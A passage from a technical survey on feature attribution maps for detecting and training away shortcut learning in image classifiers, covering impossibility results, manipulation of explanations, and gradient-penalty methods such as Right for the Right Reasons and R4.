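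These results do not contradict Bacha and George's, because the two networks are very different. Theirs had learned to recognise objects from ImageNet before it was trained on sheep with red squares, while Birchfield's learned from scratch on 600 small images. The corner plausibly dominated Birchfield's network more completely. Neither test shows how often a map will point to an absent cue, since one rests on a single published map and the other on a single network of each kind. In Birchfield's test, though, a viewer could notice that the map is repeatedly bright where the image contains nothing of interest.

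### A shortcut in how a model reads a question

Models that answer questions about images can take shortcuts that involve both the image and the text. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, built scenes of coloured shapes on a grid, with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. They trained two copies of a model. For one copy, the scenes also contained red squares that were not left of the blue circle, so the model had to use position. For the other, every red square was left of the blue circle, so counting all the red squares always gave the correct answer.

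The second model correctly answered 100% of questions about its own kind of scene and 49% of questions about the other kind. It still correctly answered all the questions that did not involve position, so the fault was in how it handled spatial relations. The first model was almost perfect throughout.

Belsare and colleagues then applied several methods that explain such models. MultiViz, which combines several views of a model, put about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP, which extends Shapley values to pairs of words and image patches, put 69% on those objects for the shortcut model and 62% for the sound one. DIME spread its attribution so widely that some of it always fell on the right objects. EMAP, which gives a single number for how much a prediction depends on combining image and text, attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power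 to that combination. The researchers conclude that the methods cannot distinguish a model that reasons about space from one that does not.

Part of this conclusion depends on how they scored the maps. Their tables test each model on its own kind of scene, and in the shortcut model's scenes every red square is a correct target. A perfect map of that model would put all its attribution on the red squares and none on the blue circle, so it would get the maximum relevance score. The two models differ in whether they use the circle and the words "left of", but a total over all relevant objects cannot show this difference. The coloured digits pose the same problem because the shortcut and the invariant feature occupy the same pixels. Applying the shortcut model to scenes with misplaced red squares separates the two models, as the fall in accuracy to 49% did without any map.

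### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

To confirm a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the cue and for the class that the cue signals. The cue also has to be visible and confined to part of the image. A bright tag is then evidence of reliance to the extent that the tag would be dark in a network that ignores it. The contrast between the two kinds of network was nearly complete in Birchfield's exercise, but slightly reversed for gradient maps of dogs in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. A reference network trained without the cue is therefore a useful control, and the balanced model in OSCAR serves a similar purpose.

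Someone who knows the spurious cue often does not need an attribution map because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, comparing the model's predictions on images with and without the cue is enough. A map is more useful when the cue is hard to add or remove, as with the chest tube in an X-ray of a collapsed lung.

To discover an unknown shortcut, a viewer has to either see images that contain the cue and realise that the highlighted region should not matter, or notice something odd in maps of images without it. The first approach fails for the blur, because a viewer who overlooks the blur will assume that a highlighted background is noise or that the model is using the scenery. It also fails for cues that people cannot see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. Automatic searches have trouble even with visible cues. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which divides images into segments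 and tests each as a possible concept. It isolated the hospital tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the images, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The second approach depends on traces like the bright empty corner, or like those that Cardozo and colleagues' classifier detected but people could not see. There is no established way to interpret such traces without examples of the same shortcut, partly because networks that behave differently can have identical maps. Ordinary-looking maps are therefore weak evidence that a network has no shortcut. Images from a new source, like the X-rays from Indiana, can give stronger evidence if the cue relates differently to the label there.

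## Different models with the same attribution

A network relies on a tag in the corner of an X-ray if changing the tag would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a family of attribution methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the tag's score alone is not enough to tell whether it would. For any score, some networks with that score react to the change and others do not.

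### Three functions with a score of 1

Take a model with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an image where the input is $x = 1$. Compare three functions that are all 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image:

$$f_1(t) = \min(2t, 1), \qquad f_2(t) = t, \qquad f_3(t) = \min(4t,\; 3 - 2t).$$

The function $f_1$ rises to 1 at $t = 0.5$ and stays flat, $f_2$ is a straight line, and $f_3$ rises to 2 at $t = 0.5$ and falls back to 1. The slope of $f_1$ is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second, the slope of $f_2$ is 1 throughout, and the slope of $f_3$ is 4 on the first half and −2 on the second. The average slope is 1 in each case, so Integrated Gradients gives all three functions a score of 1. SHAP with the same baseline gives $f(1) - f(0)$, which is also 1.

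| Function | Integrated Gradients and SHAP | Slope at $x = 1$ | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $f_3$ | 1 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If the input is the brightness of a tag, making the tag slightly brighter leaves the output of $f_1$ unchanged, raises that of $f_2$ and lowers that of $f_3$. Conversely, versions of $f_1$ that are equally flat near the image can have different scores. If $f_1$ started from −4 instead of 0 and still reached 1 at $t = 0.5$, its score would be 5, and if it were 1 everywhere, its score would be 0.

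These scores are all calculated correctly. A score of 1 is the change in output between the baseline and the image, so if 0 means that the tag is absent, the score is the effect of removing the tag. With two inputs, a score may not equal that effect. For example, both methods give each input a score of one half for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and for $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, from a baseline of $(0, 0)$. If $x_1$ is the tag and $x_2$ the lungs, removing the tag by setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the first model's output at 1 but cuts the second's to one half.

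### The theorem

The theorem covers every method that is complete, in the sense defined earlier, and linear. Linearity concerns models that add up separate functions of single inputs, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. A method is linear if each input of such a model gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, which together fix the scores of these models:

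$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

where $X$ comes from the baseline. The score depends only on the value of $f_j$ at the image and its average over the baseline.

Suppose that a user wants to tell apart two kinds of behaviour when input $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. In behaviour A the output stays constant, and in behaviour B it rises with the input. A test takes the attribution $\phi$ and answers "B" with some probability $h(\phi)$. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "A" over all models that behave as in A, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "B" over all models that behave as in B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

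$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin scores one half on both measures, and always answering "B" scores 0 and 1, so the limit is what guessing achieves.

The proof assumes that the input can vary around its present value and that the baseline has some weight outside the window of size $\delta$. With a black baseline, any pixel brighter than $\delta$ meets the second condition. Black pixels do not, but their score is zero for every model, so it is uninformative. When the baseline is the training set, one training image outside the window is enough.

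The other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that have the chosen behaviour inside the window and continue outside it as piecewise linear functions. Networks with ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite results showing that a ReLU network of moderate size can reproduce any such function exactly.

With a single baseline value, we can combine any behaviour inside the window with any score $\phi$ by drawing a straight line from the edge of the window to the height $f_j(x_j) - \phi$ at the baseline. If we do this for A and B with the same $\phi$, the test receives the same input from both models, so it returns "B" with the same probability $h(\phi)$. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - h(\phi)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(\phi)$, so their sum is at most 1.

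A and B can be chosen freely, so the result holds for other questions too. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to whether a model's output changes when a watermark's pixels change. They call this identifying spurious features, though it is a question about reliance. They also apply it to recourse, which asks whether someone such as a loan applicant should raise or lower an input to get a better result.

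### Ten networks on each of eight datasets

A theorem about all possible networks may not describe trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and wine origin, and three image datasets (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and drew 20 test examples.

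To establish the true behaviour, they made 20 copies of each example, varying a single feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, the correct answer was whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and the test checked whether the feature's score exceeded a threshold. For reliance, the correct answer was whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a reference set of similar changes, and the test used the score's absolute value. They repeated each test with 40 thresholds to trace the trade-off between false alarms and correct detections.

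SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are not both complete and linear, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with one that set each feature to its minimum, and a user would not know beforehand which to choose.

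The image results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they look, because each feature was a single pixel and the researchers sampled only ten pixels per test. A shortcut such as a hospital tag covers many pixels. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that removing one pixel is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully, which is why researchers commonly score groups of pixels instead. The SHAP software that Bilodeau and colleagues used for images also estimates scores by hiding blocks of pixels, so a pixel's score partly reflects its neighbours, while the correct answer concerned that pixel alone.

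### What the theorem leaves open

Moving from pixels to regions avoids this weakness of the experiments, but Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of inputs by summing one constructed function per input. Another reason to prefer regions is that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. For networks that predict by summing contributions, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, contributions from single features cannot match the effect of adding sets of features.

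The theorem does not cover linear models because the class is too small. If the input differs from the baseline, dividing the score by that difference gives the weight, which determines the model's behaviour everywhere.

The gradient describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, as the slopes of 0, 1 and −2 in the table show. How small is sufficient depends on the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well the remaining functions can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient at a point is not informative, because changing a function only in a tiny neighbourhood of the point can give it any slope there. For example, the slope at a point on a straight line with tiny, steep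 ripples does not reveal the line's overall direction. The gradient becomes informative if the slopes are bounded and cannot change too quickly, or if it comes with a guarantee that it varies little within a stated distance. Similarly, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with planted artefacts, SHAP did better than randomly scattered scores, so for typical models the scores may contain some information. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a small model class does not guarantee much information, using the functions $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. With $n = 2$ and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$ and the attribution is $0.36a - 1$. The slope is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the attribution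 is positive only when $a$ exceeds about 2.8, so their signs differ for 31% of the functions.

*Feature salience* (2026) reports on classifiers of everyday photographs whose training sets linked lightness to the label, balanced it across labels, or left it unchanged. For all but one attribution method, the share of attribution on the lightness channel rose when the test images were brighter and fell when they were darker. This suggests that the scores mostly followed pixel intensity, which would make them a poor guide to which network had learned to use lightness.

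The theorem doesn't apply to methods that lack completeness or linearity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property. Its scores matter only relative to one another, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Methods the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable, as with the gradient, which performed close to chance on images.

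### Maps that change while predictions stay the same

A separate problem is fragility, where the map changes and the predictions do not. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for a barely visible change to an image that would produce a map of their choosing. Writing $A(x)$ for the map and $A^{\text{target}}$ for the one they wanted, they adjusted the altered image $x'$ to minimise

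$$\|A(x') - A^{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2,$$

where $f$ stands for the network's whole output and $\gamma$ sets how strictly it must stay the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a photograph of a cat. They ran the search on 100 ImageNet images for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The altered images had maps that closely resembled the targets, and the predicted class never changed. Comparable results held for three other network designs.

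Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to curvature. A ReLU network has constant slopes within each linear piece and different slopes in the next, so a small step across a border can change the gradient abruptly. They therefore compute the map on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with the smooth function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$. As a unit's input $z$ moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of the smooth function with $\beta = 1$ goes from 0.475 to 0.525. They proved that the possible change in a normalised gradient map shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. Smoothing recovered the original maps and made new attacks much harder, but the maps then describe the smoothed copy, not the network that classifies the images.

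Later work repeats the attack with similar targets. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) limits the change in any colour value to 8 out of 255, and reports that its own method resisted the attack better than five established methods.

Someone who controls the model can alter the network instead of the images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank then adds the tax paid as an input, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. For a man with an income of 1, the contributions are as follows.

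| Model | Gender | Income | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Manipulated | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 |

Gender's share of the total absolute attribution falls from 90% to 0.1%, though its own contribution has not changed. Any share of attribution, such as the percentage that falls on a background, can be manipulated in the same way.

Images offer far more room for this because they occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If the data lie on a surface of $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, training determines the network's gradient only along the surface, not in the other $D - d$ directions. Anders and colleagues proved that, for any target map, some classifier agrees with the original on all the data and has a gradient map within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of the target. They also trained networks to copy the outputs of an original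 network while producing maps in the shape of the number 42, which changed accuracy by about 0.2 percent. They suggest keeping only the part of the map that lies along the data surface, but estimating that surface for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

Attribution maps can vary between training runs even when no one is trying to manipulate them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that retraining with a new random seed made the importance ranking of features unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. The order of two interchangeable, correlated features can flip in half of the runs. This instability may accurately reflect differences between the models. If an invariant and a spurious feature are strongly correlated in training, one run may rely on the first and the next on the second, and a map of one network is then poor evidence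 about another. Averaging over at least 25 models brought the rate of flips below 1%, but the average describes the group and not the one model in use. Coarser comparisons vary less. When Achara and colleagues retrained the three OSCAR networks with different seeds, the correlations between their region rankings stayed stable.

Training can make attribution maps more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that training on adversarially altered images yields sparser maps that change less under random noise but are sometimes brittle. Also smoothing the network's internal feature maps makes the attribution maps more coherent. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) points out that replacing ReLU can reduce a network's performance and that explicit penalties on curvature are hard to scale. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*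 (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) argues that stability matters even more when a map serves as a training signal.

### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a pixel matters, try $n$ random values up to $\delta$ away and answer "sensitive" if any of them moves the output. This test never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input, the test detects an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

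$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, an effect of 1% and changes of up to 5%, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. For several pixels at once, the fraction is raised to the power of their number, so a 90% chance takes about 22,000 runs for ten pixels and about 210 million for twenty. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that no test with the same guarantee can do much better, because the output might respond only to a rare combination of pixel values.

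An auditor who already suspects a particular feature needs far fewer runs. Testing the copyright tag took one run, on a photograph of a Ferrari with the tag pasted onto it. In the bank example, switching an applicant's gender while keeping the financial details the same lowers the score by 1.8 in both models, so this test detects the discrimination despite the manipulation.

The same bank example shows how direct queries can go wrong. Raising an applicant's income by 1 while keeping the tax fixed adds 400.1 to the manipulated score. Raising the tax along with the income, as would happen in reality, adds only 0.1. The first query describes the model's behaviour on an applicant who cannot exist. Similarly, training does little to determine how a network responds to an X-ray with a grey square over one corner. SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Günther and colleagues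 give an example in which two inputs are always equal in the data, and changing the function only where they differ can change the SHAP scores arbitrarily. Sarpong and Commey list unrealistic perturbations among the common causes of failure in attribution methods.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measures how often edited texts fall outside the data distribution of language models. It counts an edited news text as outside if the model assigns it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original texts. For an instruction-tuned model, replacing words with a mask symbol put 86% to 98% of the texts outside, compared with 4.5% to 6.4% when another language model wrote the replacements. For a version of the model fine-tuned on the task, the mask symbol put at most 1.5% outside, so whether an edited text falls outside the distribution depends on the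 model as well as the edit.

Edited images can be realistic when their parts come from real photographs, as when Sagawa and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds. But an edit can also leave a visible seam or change the lighting, and the network may respond to that instead of the feature being tested. When two features always occur together in the available data, such as a whale and the sea, every image that separates them is unlike the training images. A new environment where they occur apart supplies such images without editing.

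## Training with a penalty on attribution outside the relevant region

Someone who knows that a network relies on a hospital's tag, or on the scenery behind a bird, can try to train that reliance away. One approach, called guidance, is to mark the misleading pixels in the training images with region masks and add a term to the loss that grows with the attribution on those pixels. Unlike attribution maps, the masks contain a person's judgement of which parts of an image should not matter.

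### The original loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave the method its standard form. Let $\hat{y}_{nk}$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $k$ for image $n$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if an annotator has marked input $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

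$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \; + \; \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mu \sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}.$$

The term for right answers is the usual classification loss. The term for right reasons takes the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each input, multiplies it by the mask so that only the marked inputs count, and squares the result. The term for small weights, known as weight decay, keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small, which makes its output vary more smoothly. Later experiments suggest that much of the method's benefit came from weight decay.

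Ross and colleagues decided against also rewarding large slopes on the relevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and because the slopes should be small anyway for an image far from the decision boundary.

They also found that the penalty worked best on log probabilities, and the case of two classes suggests why. If $p$ is the probability of one class and $z$ is its log-odds, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of $z$. That factor shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so a network could avoid a penalty on the slope of $p$ by giving extreme probabilities. The slope of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)$ times the slope of $z$, and the size of this factor approaches 1 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

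An image without a mask has $A_{nd} = 0$ everywhere and contributes only to the ordinary loss, so annotators need not mark every image. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues generated 5 × 5 images that could be classified perfectly by either of two rules, one about the colours of the corner pixels and one about the top row. With no marked images, their network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the training set, made it learn the top-row rule. About 50 marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

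### Decoy MNIST

Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with an added shortcut. Every image has a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the square's shade is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so it reveals the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 96% test accuracy on the original digits. On Decoy MNIST, the same network reached 99.6% training accuracy but 55% test accuracy. With a mask marking every square, the penalty brought test accuracy back to the level of the original digits.

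The method also applies to tabular data. Ross and colleagues joined a table of tumour measurements to a table of flower measurements, so that either half could predict the label. A network trained on the joined table was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test data. When they penalised the network's gradients on those columns during training, removing the columns made almost no difference to accuracy.

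The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose because the usual criterion is accuracy on held-out data from the same source, which favours a network that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the loss terms for right answers and right reasons are similar in size. On Decoy MNIST, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger $\lambda$ the penalty outweighed the label loss and the network fell to chance accuracy.

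### What the penalty costs in familiar data

The two-feature model from earlier shows what the penalty does when nothing else gets in the way. There, $x_1$ was invariant, $x_2$ was the more accurate predictor in environment A, and the relation between $x_2$ and the label reversed in environment B. In a linear model the slope with respect to $x_2$ is the weight $w_2$, so penalising it on every training example adds $\lambda w_2^2$ to the average squared error. The best weights in environment A then satisfy

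$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + (1.25 + \lambda)\, w_2 = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \quad w_2 = \frac{2}{3 + 4\lambda}.$$

| Model | $w_1$, $w_2$ | Share of the output from $x_2$ at (1, 1) | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.17, 0.67 | 80% | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.36, 0.29 | 44% | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 0.48, 0.05 | 9% | 86.4% | 81.6% |
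| $x_1$ alone | 0.50, 0 | 0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy by 3.4 points in environment A and raises it by 48.4 in environment B. Increasing it further to 10 lowers accuracy by another 8.9 points in A and raises it by another 24.2 in B. The loss in environment A is unavoidable, because $x_2$ carries information about the label there and the penalised model stops using it. Choosing $\lambda$ by held-out accuracy in environment A would therefore give $\lambda = 0$. The penalty is worthwhile only if the model will be used on data like those from environment B, which cannot be determined from environment A.

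The penalty also enforces the mask even when it is wrong. If the annotator had marked $x_1$ as irrelevant by mistake, a strong penalty would leave a model that uses only $x_2$, with 97.7% accuracy in environment A and 2.3% in environment B. Marking a suppressor variable as irrelevant only does harm. In the example where $x_1 = y + d$ and $x_2 = d$, the model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts $y$ perfectly. If $d$ has a variance of 1 and the penalty removes $x_2$, accuracy falls to 84.1% in every environment where the two inputs share the disturbance.

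### Why a flat slope at the training images is not enough

Flattening a linear model at one point flattens it everywhere, because its slope is constant, but a deep network's slope varies from point to point. For example, the function $\min(2t, 1)$ from the previous section is flat at $t = 1$. If $t is the brightness of a tag, the penalty is zero for an image with $t = 1$, even though removing the tag changes the output from 1 to 0.

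The same loophole exists in Decoy MNIST, where the square in each training image has one of only ten shades of grey, 25 levels apart. A network could infer the digit from the shade without incurring a penalty on any training image if its response were flat at those ten shades and rose steeply between them.

To see what would close the loophole, suppose that the slope with respect to a masked input changes by at most $M$ when the input changes by one unit. Then a change of size $\delta$ in that input can move the output by at most

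$$|f(x + \delta) - f(x)| \;\le\; |f'(x)|\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} M \delta^2.$$

The penalty shrinks only the term with $f'(x)$. For a large change, such as removing a tag, the term with $M$ can be much bigger. In a network with ReLU units, the slope jumps at some points, so no finite $M$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee. Weight decay reduces the curvature of the whole function, but it also makes the network less sensitive to the pixels that should matter.

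*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) tested the gradient penalty on a small network with two inputs, one of which was a shortcut. Without weight decay, the decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut at each training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it. The paper also proves that, for functions drawn from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth functions), some dependence on the shortcut remains even if the slope along it is exactly zero at every training point. This dependence is proportional to how quickly the functions typically vary, so reducing it requires functions that are smoother in every direction.

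The gradient penalty can also flatten the network's response to the relevant region. Heo and colleagues measured this side effect on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image is a coloured decoy that reveals the label, the other half is the digit, and the two halves swap places at random. The penalty reduced the slopes on the decoy to a median size of 0.0023, but they were still about a quarter as large as the slopes on the digit, so the penalty had flattened the network's response to both. Ghitu and colleagues report something similar for photographs of skin lesions. After training with the penalty, the network hardly responded to changes in either the masked area or the lesion.

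### Changing the masked region during training

Heo and colleagues propose changing the masked pixels directly and requiring the network to stay right. With $m$ as the mask, which is 1 on irrelevant pixels, and $\ell$ as the classification loss, they minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ can change each masked pixel by up to $\kappa$. Ross and colleagues had avoided perturbations because someone has to decide which changes make sense for each kind of data. The advantage is that training now covers a whole range of values for the tag, not just its slope at one value.

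Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The one that takes the least compute replaces the maximum with an average over random noise. Another, projected gradient descent, starts from the image and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss most, staying within the allowed range. This finds a change that gives a high loss, but not necessarily the highest.

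Interval bound propagation, Heo and colleagues' third approximation, gives each masked pixel a range of values and computes the resulting range at every unit. A unit that computes $2a - 3b$, with $a$ and $b$ both between 0 and 1, has an output between −3 and 2. The network then trains on the worst case, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for the others. The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. If $a$ and $b$ equal the same pixel, then $a - b$ is always zero, but the computed range is −1 to 1. The excess width grows from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

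Adding random noise to the masked pixels can fail to remove a shortcut that covers many of them. In a linear model, adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a masked input raises the average squared error by $\sigma^2 w^2$, just as the gradient penalty does with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Suppose that a shortcut covers $D$ pixels, each equal to the label, and that the one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Heo and colleagues show that training with noise on the masked pixels gives each of them a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the relevant input a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, ten shortcut pixels together get half of the weight, and 390 get 97.5%, because the noise averages out across the pixels.

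The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for their version of Decoy MNIST and two real datasets. The plant dataset contains images of leaves to classify as healthy or diseased, and networks had learned to use the nutrient solution behind the leaf. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions, but none of the cancerous ones, have a coloured patch stuck on the skin beside them.

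| Training | Decoy MNIST (Heo's version) | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise in the masked region | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Projected gradient descent and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

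Neither approach performs well alone on Decoy MNIST, but the combinations reach 95% or more. Interval bounds keep the network's response to the digit large but leave some of its response to the decoy, which fills half the image. The gradient penalty suppresses the response to both the decoy and the digit. The combinations help less on the real datasets. The plant test also favours every method that ignores the background, because the test images come from the same laboratory with the background replaced by a uniform colour.

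On ISIC, the accuracies for each group are less encouraging than the worst-group accuracy. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%. Part of the original 79.6% probably came from the shortcut, since a missing patch is evidence of cancer in the training images, but a clinic using the penalized model would still miss more cancers. Adding projected gradient descent recovered some of the loss, giving 70.4% on cancerous lesions and 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch.

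### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", combines the two ideas in one term. It is the work of Ghitu and colleagues, and two of them also worked on the paper by Heo and colleagues. As mentioned earlier, maps can change drastically when an image changes imperceptibly, which makes the gradient at a single point a poor training signal. R4 therefore penalises the largest gradient that the masked region can reach:

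$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|.$$

If the masked part of the gradient is at most $\delta^*$ throughout this neighbourhood, then a change of size $\epsilon$ in the masked pixels can move the output by at most $\delta^* \epsilon$, because the change in output is the sum of the slopes along the way. This closes the loophole in Decoy MNIST as long as $\epsilon$ is large enough to span the gap between two shades. (Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, with an extra factor of $1 + \epsilon/2$. Their proof assumes that a limit on the slope also limits the curvature, which is not true in general, but the simpler bound does not need the assumption.)

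The maximum is again infeasible to compute exactly, and the three approximations mirror those of Heo and colleagues. Rand-R4 samples random changes to the masked region and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change by gradient steps. Cert-R4 propagates intervals through both the forward and the backward pass of the network to bound every gradient, which gives an upper bound on the maximum. As written, all three formulas measure only how far the gradient moves from its value at $x$. A linear model would then receive no penalty however heavily it weighted the tag, so the penalty must also include the size of the gradient, as the objective does.

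The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs. Decoy MNIST here has small grey squares, as in the original.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
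| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 scores 72 points higher than ordinary training, and the original penalty gains 63 of those points. The remaining 9 are a clear improvement, since Cert-R4 varies by only 0.4 points between runs. The ranking is much less certain on the real datasets. Rand-R4 leads on ISIC, but its lead over Cert-R4 is smaller than the variation between Cert-R4's runs, and on the plant images Rand-R4's results varied by 29 points between runs. A developer with a new dataset would have to try several versions of the penalty, and comparing them requires some images in which the shortcut fails.

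R4 can give higher average accuracy than the original penalty. On ISIC, the original penalty lowered the average from 82.0% to 72.5%, while Rand-R4 raised it to 87.3%. But Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy dropped rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, even though its gradients in the masked region stayed almost constant. This is probably because its intervals are loose, and training against an exaggerated worst case can also suppress useful responses.

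### Using the masks without an attribution loss

Guided training adds a mask and a loss on the attributions to ordinary training. Measuring the loss's contribution means comparing it with methods that use the same masks differently. The simplest is to edit the training images, for example by replacing the background with a uniform colour or with the background of another photograph.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, made this comparison for their own selective penalty. Their method divides each image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the prediction when shown alone and destroys it when removed. It penalises only the regions in that set that lie outside the mask. To save computation, it does this at every tenth training step, and only for images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

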